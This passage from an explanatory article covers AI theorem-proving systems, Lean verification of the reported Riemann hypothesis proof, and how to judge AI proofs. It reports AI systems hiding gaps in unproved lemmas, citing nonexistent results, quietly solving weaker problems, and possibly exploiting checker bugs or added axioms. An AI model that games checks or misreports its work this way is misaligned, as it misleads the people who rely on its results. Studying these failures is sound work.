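Two of the nine, both parts of problem 12, had been open for 56 years. The problem concerns infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members. The first part is to determine whether such a set can have, for every large N, at least some fixed multiple of √N members up to N. The agent built one from widely spaced blocks of numbers. It chose their remainders so that a number in one block can't divide a sum that includes a number from a later block, and it arranged each block to rule out the remaining cases. Checking a long list of cases would not have produced this construction.

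The second test used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which also records conjectures about its sequences. Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 conjectures, leaving out famous ones and favouring those that seemed suitable for automated proof. An agent then translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped for technical reasons. Agent D settled 44 of the remaining 492, or 9%, and people checked that the statements were correct and the results new.

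Mathematicians also used the system in their own research. It settled two of four open questions in algebraic geometry, including one that had been open for about 15 years. In optimisation, it proved a faster convergence rate for a known algorithm after choosing the algorithm's step sizes itself.

In the highest-rated sketches for unsolved problems, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other sketches, it relied on "known results" that did not exist. A human or model reviewer might have accepted some of these arguments in a prose proof, but the gaps were still marked `sorry`, so none of the sketches counted as a proof.

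### The simplest agent against the full system

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested all four agents on the nine Erdős problems that agent D had solved. They ran C and D ten times on each problem, with ten sub-agents per run. For A and B, they made 100 runs with a single sub-agent each, divided them into ten groups of ten, and counted a group as successful if any of its runs found a proof. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

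| Erdős problem | A: simple loops | B: with AlphaProof | C: with shared sketches | D: full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12(ii) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 (variant) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 (variant) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 741(i) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 741(ii) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 846 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The simplest agent solved all nine problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents on problems 125 and 138 but cost roughly twice as much on the others. The average cost per proof ranged from less than $25 on problem 741(ii), with any agent, to around $1,000 on problem 152, with the most expensive setup. These figures exclude the cost of running AlphaProof, about $60 per problem, which would not change the comparison much.

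Shared sketches did not help on their own, since agent C did no better than A on any problem and much worse on 138 and 152. The advantage of the full system, D, on 125 may be real, but five successes against one is weak evidence. If two equally good systems had six successes between them, a gap at least that large in D's favour would occur about 7% of the time. D's disadvantage on 152 is much harder to attribute to chance.

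The results also give a rough success rate per run for the simple loop. If runs are independent, a single run probably solves problem 125 about 1% of the time, since one group in ten succeeded, and problem 152 about 15% of the time, since eight in ten did. Every group succeeded on the other seven problems, which would be unlikely if the rate for a single run were much below 15%. The number of runs therefore mattered a great deal for problem 125 but much less for most of the others.

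However, the full system had already solved all of these problems. Nobody ran agent A on the other 344, so it might have solved some that D missed. A's success rate on a typical open problem is surely far lower. Agent D was also lucky to solve problem 152 in the main run, because it did so only once in ten later runs. Running D again on all 353 problems would probably solve a few more.

Changing the model made far more difference than changing the search. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the simple loop with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 100 sub-agents and a limit of 24 hours. Neither solved any of the nine problems, and giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof didn't help. AlphaProof alone also solved none of them, with about 64 hours of computing on a specialised chip for each problem. The 100 sub-agents running a weaker model should have solved at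 least the easier problems if the amount of search explained the results. The proofs seem to depend mainly on how well the model chooses what to try, which is evidence against brute force.

### A better model or a better search

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) later tested simple agents on the same 492 conjectures. The agents were newer models with a command line, a text editor and a tool showing how much of their budget remained. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures in one run each, compared with 44 for AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar cost of about $10 per solved conjecture. A stricter checking program accepted 144 of the 147. Google DeepMind had checked the Lean statements for its 44 by hand. Adamczewski did not do this for the 147, so errors in the statements may have made some of them easy to settle.

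The models in this test were two to three months newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, so the result can't show that the simple agent was a better design. Adamczewski also compared designs directly on a random sample of 100 conjectures. Letting the models delegate work to sub-agents and keep a permanent memory did not improve their scores, and neither did access to 476,000 mathematics papers. With ten times the budget, the models solved about ten more conjectures in every hundred.

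A fairer test of the search method keeps the model the same. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, built a simple loop called h1 and ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that AlphaProof Nexus uses, on six of the nine Erdős problems. On five of them, leaving out 125, the results were as follows:

| System | Average success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
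| AlphaProof Nexus agent A, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus agent D, one run | 76% | $317 |

Including failed attempts raises h1's cost only to $138. At this budget, a longer attempt was also better value than restarting, since groups of three h1 attempts needed $202 to reach at least the same success rate. But a single attempt can be very long, and in one of h1's successful runs on other problems, the model stopped to summarise its progress and start afresh 1,123 times.

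h1 doesn't tell the model how to organise a proof, but its design still affects how many problems the model solves. With Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of the 100 Putnam problems used by Requena and colleagues, while AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof each time, whereas h1 makes small edits and gets feedback on each one. Of the AxProverBase drafts that Lean rejected, 42% failed because they tried to load a part of the library that didn't exist, which can't happen in h1 because it loads all of Mathlib in advance. Without its tools for looking things up and testing fragments, h1 solved only 49 problems. Requena and colleagues had found that search tools added little, but their agent could use them only once before each draft. A model can therefore look much weaker than it is if the program around it makes Lean awkward to use.

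On the six Erdős problems, a single attempt with detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed instructions included a direction not to give up because a problem is open.

Problem 125 remains the strongest evidence for elaborate search. All 16 of h1's attempts on it ended because Lean took too long to check the file, while agent D solved it in half its runs. Moalla and colleagues think the way to fix repeated timeouts is to improve the connection to Lean rather than change the search method, but they have not shown that a better connection would be enough to solve 125.

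## How to check a formal proof: the Riemann hypothesis as an example

AlphaProof Nexus and h1 stop searching when Lean accepts a proof. A reader told that an AI result is "verified in Lean" still has four things to check: whether Lean's trusted core accepts every step, whether the proof contains gaps or extra assumptions, whether independently written checkers agree, and whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Computers can settle the first three, but the fourth needs a person who understands the mathematics.

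The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a good example because at first people had almost nothing besides these checks to judge it by. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's language model. He released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note in place of a paper.

### The trusted core

Tactics such as `ring_nf` are complicated programs that could contain mistakes, but a Lean proof doesn't depend on their being right. A tactic produces a fully explicit proof in which every step applies one of a fixed set of logical rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. If a faulty tactic produces a bad step, the kernel rejects it.

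Reliable checking matters more as proofs get longer because even rare mistakes add up, as with the chain of facts behind Danus's matroid theorem. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas.

Lean normally sends each step to the kernel while it compiles a file, but a file can get around this. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* collects seven short Lean files that all compile. Five of them seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number. One of the seven skips the kernel. To catch this, a checker has to replay the compiled files, sending every step through the kernel.

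### Gaps and added axioms

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and authors can add their own. Someone who wanted a quick proof of the Riemann hypothesis could write this:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts a proof that relies on an added axiom, because the theorem does follow from that axiom. The placeholder `sorry` has much the same effect. A list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics includes the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with `sorry` in place of a proof, so the hypothesis is stated correctly but not proved.

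The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those used deep in the library, and reveals any `sorry`. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three axioms. One lets equivalent statements count as equal, another does the same for objects that a construction groups together, and the third is the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely. Anything else on the list needs an explanation. The command exposes two more of Sonny's files.

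### Independent checkers

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs, which AI models became very good at finding in 2026. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that past bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. Nobody seems to have caught an AI doing so on its own initiative. Breitner (2026), a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has seen agents try to exploit such bugs only when asked to. Aaronson also notes that no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction by November 2026, while several without a Lean proof had.

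The usual defence is to export the proof to a plain file and run it through several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof would then have to exploit a bug in every checker. Lean now comes with four extra checkers, called nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, according to its creator de Moura in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

Con-leche comes with a formal proof that everything it accepts holds in a model built from ordinary set theory, provided that set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker's code and addresses doubts about Lean's logic, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both.

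Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Readers who don't want to rely on a checker Claude wrote to check Claude's own work can give more weight to nanoda and lean4lean, which were already in use.

### Matching the statement to the problem

Sonny's other three files pass every automatic check because the errors are in their definitions. If a file defines "prime" to include 1, a proof that 1 is prime will pass, and only someone who reads the definition will notice the problem.

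Such errors can be hard to see. The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, is far harder than Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Here is a plausible attempt to state it in Lean:

```lean
def TwinPrimeConjecture : Prop :=
  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p > N ∧ q > N ∧ p ≠ q ∧
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p - q) ^ 2 ≤ 4
```

In words, beyond every N there are two different primes whose squared difference is at most 4. On paper this is a correct version of the conjecture, since squaring removes the sign and the order of the primes doesn't matter. But the symbol ℕ makes p and q natural numbers, and in Lean subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 11 − 97 is 0. Any two different primes therefore qualify if the smaller one comes first, and the formal statement follows from Euclid's theorem in a few lines. That proof would pass every kernel, with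 no gaps and no extra axioms. To repair the statement, the author has to do the subtraction in the integers, where 11 − 97 is −86.

An error can also make a statement too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false, and no proof of it will compile. Such a mistake wastes the searcher's time but does not produce a false success. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, especially with automated search, because an agent that tries many approaches is likely to find the easy proof. This may have happened with some of the 147 OEIS conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled.

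A program can compare two Lean statements symbol by symbol, but the original problem exists only in ordinary mathematical language, so a person has to decide whether a Lean statement captures it.

How much that person must read depends on the problem. Mathlib does not yet contain the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, so one Lean statement of it relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement needs are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That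 is reasonable, since a wrongly defined group would usually leave a real one off the list and make the theorem false, but the theorem could still be proved with a definition that was too loose.

Lean code released with a paper sometimes doesn't state the paper's main theorem. According to the Xena post, this is true of about 38 of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it proved the conjecture.

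### The Riemann hypothesis and its Lean statement

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances for the numbers below a million gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes. The true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130, well under 1,000, the square root of a million. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error for primes below x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

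The usual statement of the Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which Riemann used to study the primes. When s is greater than 1, zeta of s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to complex numbers. The function is zero at every negative even number, and these are called the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½, which puts them all on one vertical line. A zero off the line would mean larger errors in estimates of how many primes there are up to a given number.

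Mathlib's version, which the mathematician Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces, takes only a couple of lines. With the conditions in a different order and slightly simpler notation, it amounts to this:

```lean
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

The formal statement covers every complex number s at which zeta is zero. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the one point where the zeta function is mathematically undefined but Lean still assigns it a value, as it does for every function at every input. Another condition excludes the trivial zeros, using n + 1 instead of n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The statement claims that every remaining s has real part ½.

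This still relies on `riemannZeta` being the Riemann zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the surrounding theory and a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... This work would probably have exposed a seriously wrong definition. The statement was also in print more than a year before Alpöge had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

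Another check is to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that does not mention the zeta function. The inequality holds exactly when the Riemann hypothesis does. Maier reports that volunteers derived it by combining Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalisation, and that this result also passed the checks.

### How the Lean community certified the proof

*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines in Alpöge's release. Five theorems state the results. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four cover the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern primes in sequences like the one above. The proof does not cover the broader families of functions that mathematicians sometimes include in the "generalised Riemann hypothesis".

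Volunteers began checking the files within hours. A day later came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement expressing "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The results were as follows:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| The code compiles | All 175,187 files, with no errors |
| Lean's kernel accepts every step | Yes, in a second pass over every file |
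| No gaps or added axioms | The five theorems use only the three standard axioms |
| Other checkers agree | nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron all accept |
| The theorem proved is the one in Mathlib | Two separate comparison programs confirm it |
| Mathlib's statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |

The comparison in the fifth row is necessary because a library this large could redefine a term somewhere, so that the last line looks right but means something else. The volunteers wrote a short file that contains the statement and loads only Mathlib. The comparison programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement and used the same definitions. The checkers worked from an exported copy of the proof, which contains no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could have interfered with them.

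Checking the proof took far less effort than finding it must have. In Sutherland's runs, con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. He published his logs and the exported proof, and dozens of other people compiled the code and obtained the same export. This matters because he ran the checks through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which might look like a conflict of interest.

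Some of the runs had problems, but none of these pointed to an error in the mathematics. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it, and newer versions accepted it. According to Maier, Lean's own kernels were still checking the exported copy on the morning after the joint statement, although they had already accepted every file in the earlier pass.

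On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems, based on the original. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks the next day, including a five-hour run with six kernels. The proof of the hypothesis therefore no longer depends on the original 17 million lines.

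### How Alpöge and Claude found it

None of these checks used information about where the proof came from. The main source on its origin is Alpöge's own note, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. The note's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI released results that included two proofs of the weaker "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, and ends with the full result on 16 November.

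The argument derives from a method by Sergei Stepanov, who used it on a version of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns polynomials instead of whole numbers. His method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats. If such a polynomial has a tenfold root at every solution of some equation, the equation has at most ten solutions. One finds multiplicities by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

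Alpöge says he was already trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and that he guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Those ideas led him and Claude to consider theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry. A chain of these lifts could stand in for multiplicity. Claude then proposed using about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge counts this among tens of moments that left him in awe, and says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

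*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the finished argument. The chains of lifts, together with other tools from number theory, give an upper bound on certain sums over primes. A zero to the right of the line would make one of these sums exceed the bound, so there are no zeros there. Any non-trivial zero to the left of the line would have a mirror image on the right, so there are none on the left either.

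If this account is accurate, Claude chose at least some steps because of the structure of the problem, which counts as reasoning in the sense used here. But Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and the announcement came the day after its shares began trading, though he says the cynical reading of that timing is false. His expertise also makes the case a poor test of what Claude can do alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes him trying repeatedly with Claude to get closer to the result, whereas almost all of OpenAI's October results came from a simple prompt. Alpöge supplied much of the early guidance, and only a record of the sessions could show how much Claude would have needed.

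### What the length does and doesn't show

Williams (2026) observes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Riemann proof's 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written. That length does not by itself show brute force. Anthropic had already used Claude to write 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had known how to prove since the 1990s. Claude can evidently produce a huge amount of code when the main ideas are already available. Most of the Riemann proof's length was also avoidable, since Sernau's version is about 230 times shorter.

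Alpöge also tried to get Claude to write the proof out for human readers. The attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, about one for every 70 lines of Lean, so it hardly condensed the formal proof. He decided not to publish what he called a "massive unreadable travesty of 'slop'". He wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics himself, though he expected others to simplify the argument quickly. Some critics, including De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that without a readable version the result should not count as a proof at all.

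The length of a proof can't replace a count of attempts, and the published accounts of this proof don't give the number of agents, failed approaches or tokens, or the cost. Anthropic disclosed more about a smaller result in August 2026, when an unreleased Claude model raised the share of non-trivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic described this as an unintended by-product of a request to work on the hypothesis itself. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 sub-agents, and wrote 31 million tokens in total.

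The November proof almost certainly took much more output than the August run. If a line of Lean averages ten tokens, the released files come to about 170 million tokens, more than five times the August total. Ordinary programs may have generated some of the more repetitive files, which would lower the figure, but the figure also leaves out every failed draft and all of Claude's working. One copy of a model writing 100 tokens a second would need about 20 days to produce that much text, so Alpöge probably had many copies running at once. Most of that output could have gone into writing out details after the main ideas were in place, and without a record of the failures, we can't tell how much searching it took to find those ideas.

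## How to judge a proof that no computer has checked

The checks that settled the Riemann hypothesis all start from Lean code. Without such code, a wrong proof by a language model can be hard to tell from a right one.

A polished research paper used to be some evidence that its argument was sound, because an author who could write one usually knew the subject. A language model has learned the style of such papers from many examples, and it writes in that style whether or not the argument works. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts refereed 39 AI solutions to unpublished research problems. The solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. One solution to a problem about matroids was clear and readable, but its most important step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited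 well-known works irrelevant to the claim. A reader with little time should therefore start with the hardest step.

### Errors that recur

Sometimes a model solves an easier problem than the one set, and the difference can be as small as the order of a few words. "Every number has a larger number" is true, but "some number is larger than every number" is false. Similarly, Question 2 in the first round of First Proof asked for one function that works for every member of a large family, but some answers built a different function for each member, which mathematicians already knew how to do. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) says that some of these answers included a note that they solved a weaker problem, but others did not.

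Other proofs skip cases. On a problem about lattices, a system called Momus split the argument into cases, proved an easy one, and then used an unjustified claim to declare the theorem proved. The referees found no mathematical errors before that claim, so a reader who stopped early would have missed the gap.

A misquoted theorem can be harder to catch, because the mistake may be a single word. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem about random processes as if it held everywhere, but the published version holds only "almost everywhere", which means that any exceptions are negligible, like a few points on a line. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

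The same model also made up a theorem. Asked to prove a statement contributed by the geometer Larry Guth, it attributed an essentially identical statement to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such result. This false citation made the rest of the proof trivial. A reader can often catch this kind of error by opening the cited paper, without following the proof.

### What a verifier's approval is worth

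A model can read far more draft proofs than an expert can, so most systems use a model to filter their output. The chance that a proof the model accepts is correct depends on what fraction of the drafts were correct.

Suppose that 0.2% of drafts are right, and that the verifier accepts 90% of right drafts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 drafts, 200 are right and 180 of these pass. The other 99,800 are wrong, and 4,990 of these pass. Only 180 of the 5,170 accepted drafts are right, or about 3.5%, even though the verifier judges 95% of all drafts correctly. In general,

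share of accepted drafts that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

where p is the share of all drafts that are right, a is the share of right drafts that the verifier accepts, and b is the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. A better prover helps as much as a better verifier. If 20% of the drafts were right, 82% of those accepted by the same verifier would be right.

Repeated checks help a lot if their mistakes are independent. Each check that a draft passes then multiplies the odds that it is right by a/b, which is 18 in this example. But suppose that 1% of wrong drafts contain an error that the verifier never detects, however many times it runs, and that it still accepts 5% of wrong drafts overall on the first check.

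| Checks passed | Share right, independent mistakes | Share right, with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 39% | 12% |
| 3 | 92% | 13% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 12% |

If the checker has the blind spot, about 1,000 wrong drafts pass every check, and further checks mostly remove correct drafts. Even if its mistakes are independent from one check to the next, four checks reject about a third of the correct drafts.

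Retrying until the verifier accepts a proof makes it more likely that a false proof gets through. If each wrong draft has an independent 5% chance of passing, a system that makes 100 attempts to prove a false statement will return a "proof" more than 99% of the time. Aletheia retries in this way up to a limit, which may partly explain why most of its accepted Erdős answers were wrong. So a prose proof that only a model has checked deserves more suspicion if it came after thousands of attempts than if it came on the first.

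Models do make the same mistakes. On question 7 of the first round, two answers, one written with web search and one without, relied on the same false lemma about maps that leave no point fixed. (Shifting every point on the number line by the same distance is a counterexample.) On a probability problem in the second round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA system built on it used very similar pairs of lemmas, and both attributed them to papers that don't seem to contain them. The UCLA version of one lemma was false. A reviewer based on the same model might well have found these lemmas plausible too.

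The number of reviews a proof has passed matters less than how much the reviewers differ from one another. Liu describes a manuscript on a conjecture in representation theory that GPT-6 Pro drafted and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed. A separate AI checking system, OSVerify, then found a major error. After GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no errors, but OSVerify found another one that invalidated the proof. OSVerify also found, in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, a nontrivial mistake that the company's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions still held.

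A panel of different models can mislead as well. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that sends each proof to Gemini, GPT and Claude models. In one example, two of them judged a proof wrong and the third returned a technical error. The software recorded the error as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. Model judges also reject correct proofs. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), one judge compared AI proofs with a more extensive human proof and marked three wrong for leaving out a case about cubes. Two experts reversed the verdicts because the problem hadn't asked for that case.

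### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof provides some of the best evidence on how often AI research proofs hold up when experts read them. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of roughly five pages or less. They had first tried about 20 questions on public models and kept only those for which the models found no existing answer. Anyone could then try the questions with any AI system, with web search, for about a week before the solutions came out. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not enforce rules on human help or formally grade the entries.

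The organisers also tested Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro themselves, using one prompt that allowed web search and one that discouraged it. The person who set each question then commented on the best answers.

| Question | Subject | Best answers from the public models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Cited a rough sketch on the author's homepage as a detailed proof |
| 2 | Representation theory | Began correctly, then relied on a false "standard" result |
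| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Used an all-purpose method that the question had ruled out |
| 4 | Roots of polynomials | Followed a strategy that can't work and left out the ending |
| 5 | Algebraic topology | Stated the theorem correctly but garbled parts of the proof |
| 6 | Graph theory | Gemini's proof ended vaguely; ChatGPT said it could not answer |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Relied on a false lemma |
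| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Solved the problem near each corner but joined the pieces wrongly |
| 9 | Tensors | Essentially correct, with a different argument from the author's |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct, and more efficient than the author's solution |

Only two of the ten answers turned out to be correct, and both were close to existing work. Question 9 extends a theorem that its author published in 2024. Tammy Kolda, who set question 10, searched for the main idea of the model's answer and found it in an existing paper that the model had not cited.

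OpenAI published an unreleased model's attempts at all ten questions while the model was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives five of them, on questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed its answer to question 2 was correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. A week after the release, experts were still reviewing several of the other attempts.

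OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and they asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented. They also passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some questions they chose the best of a few attempts. The central ideas may still have come from the model, but a person who picks the best attempt is doing the verifier's job. The five successes therefore don't show how often one unaided run would succeed.

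*Mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had the best result. But its six correct answers also depended on human judgement, because the count takes the better of two runs on each question.

Informal discussion was a poor way to settle such claims. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that some solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that the organisers sometimes could hardly tell how much of the work humans had done.

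### The refereed rounds of June and October

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system received ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages, and had 24 hours and no human help. The systems could use only models available to the public, and the organisers published their code and logs. Two or three experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In doubtful cases, the referees asked themselves whether they would trust a competent mathematician's correction of the error without checking it.

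| System | Solutions that passed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, mainly GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but only 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed, and it took an expert to tell which. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, told the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

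Technical faults affected two of the systems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) explains that its system returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated timeouts, although ChatGPT solved that problem by itself. The Momus team found signs that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted parts of its run.

ChatGPT's five successes are evidence against brute force on problems of this size. According to the logs, it wrote about 50,000 tokens per solved problem, including its working, which is enough for several full drafts but not for thousands. However, one of the five, a problem about Möbius bands, was easier than it looked. Three systems closely followed a published proof of a similar theorem, and two of them never cited it.

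ProofCouncil's solution to a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation was the most original. The system proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human authors had, using a different method. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless.

In the third round, in October, an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank one or one acknowledged to be partial scored zero for correctness (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). The scale ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, a system should submit a solution only when it is more likely to be right than wrong.

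First Proof (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total, and that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. MerLean, which combines Astra with another model, solved four, so extra scaffolding doesn't always help. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Siege, based on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted five solutions, of which three were correct, and declined the other five problems. It also reports that Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, solved none.

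The leading systems' scores rose between June and October, but the problems and the scoring also changed, so the rounds can't be combined into one success rate. A solution can be scored as correct even if it has small, easily fixed errors, and the score doesn't measure whether it credits earlier work. The referees considered the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

### A rejected proof that was nearly right

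A rejected proof may still contain the right idea. When Marc Lackenby asked the AI co-mathematician whether every finite group has a just finite presentation, the system first returned a proof that it had itself marked as incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway and found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy", as Zheng and colleagues recount. The reviewer agent's criticism showed him where the gap was, and he realised he knew how to fill it.

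In his paper *Every finite group admits a just finite presentation* (2026), Lackenby explains that the argument splits into cases and that the system could not complete one of them. He solved that case, and the system confirmed his fix and wrote it up. He then extended the result to related kinds of presentation, and a final AI review found two minor issues. The journal's referee noticed that a small extension of the proof would give another theorem.

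The reviewer was right to reject the draft, but its explanation was more useful than the verdict. If the system had deleted rejected drafts, Lackenby would never have seen the strategy. The case also shows why you can't tell from a finished proof who did what. The system supplied most of the argument but needed an expert to complete the proof.

### Grades of evidence

The following grades run roughly from weakest to strongest. They concern whether a result is correct, not how the system found it.

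1. The developer announces a result without a proof that others can check. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. It had in fact found existing solutions in the literature, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems database, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

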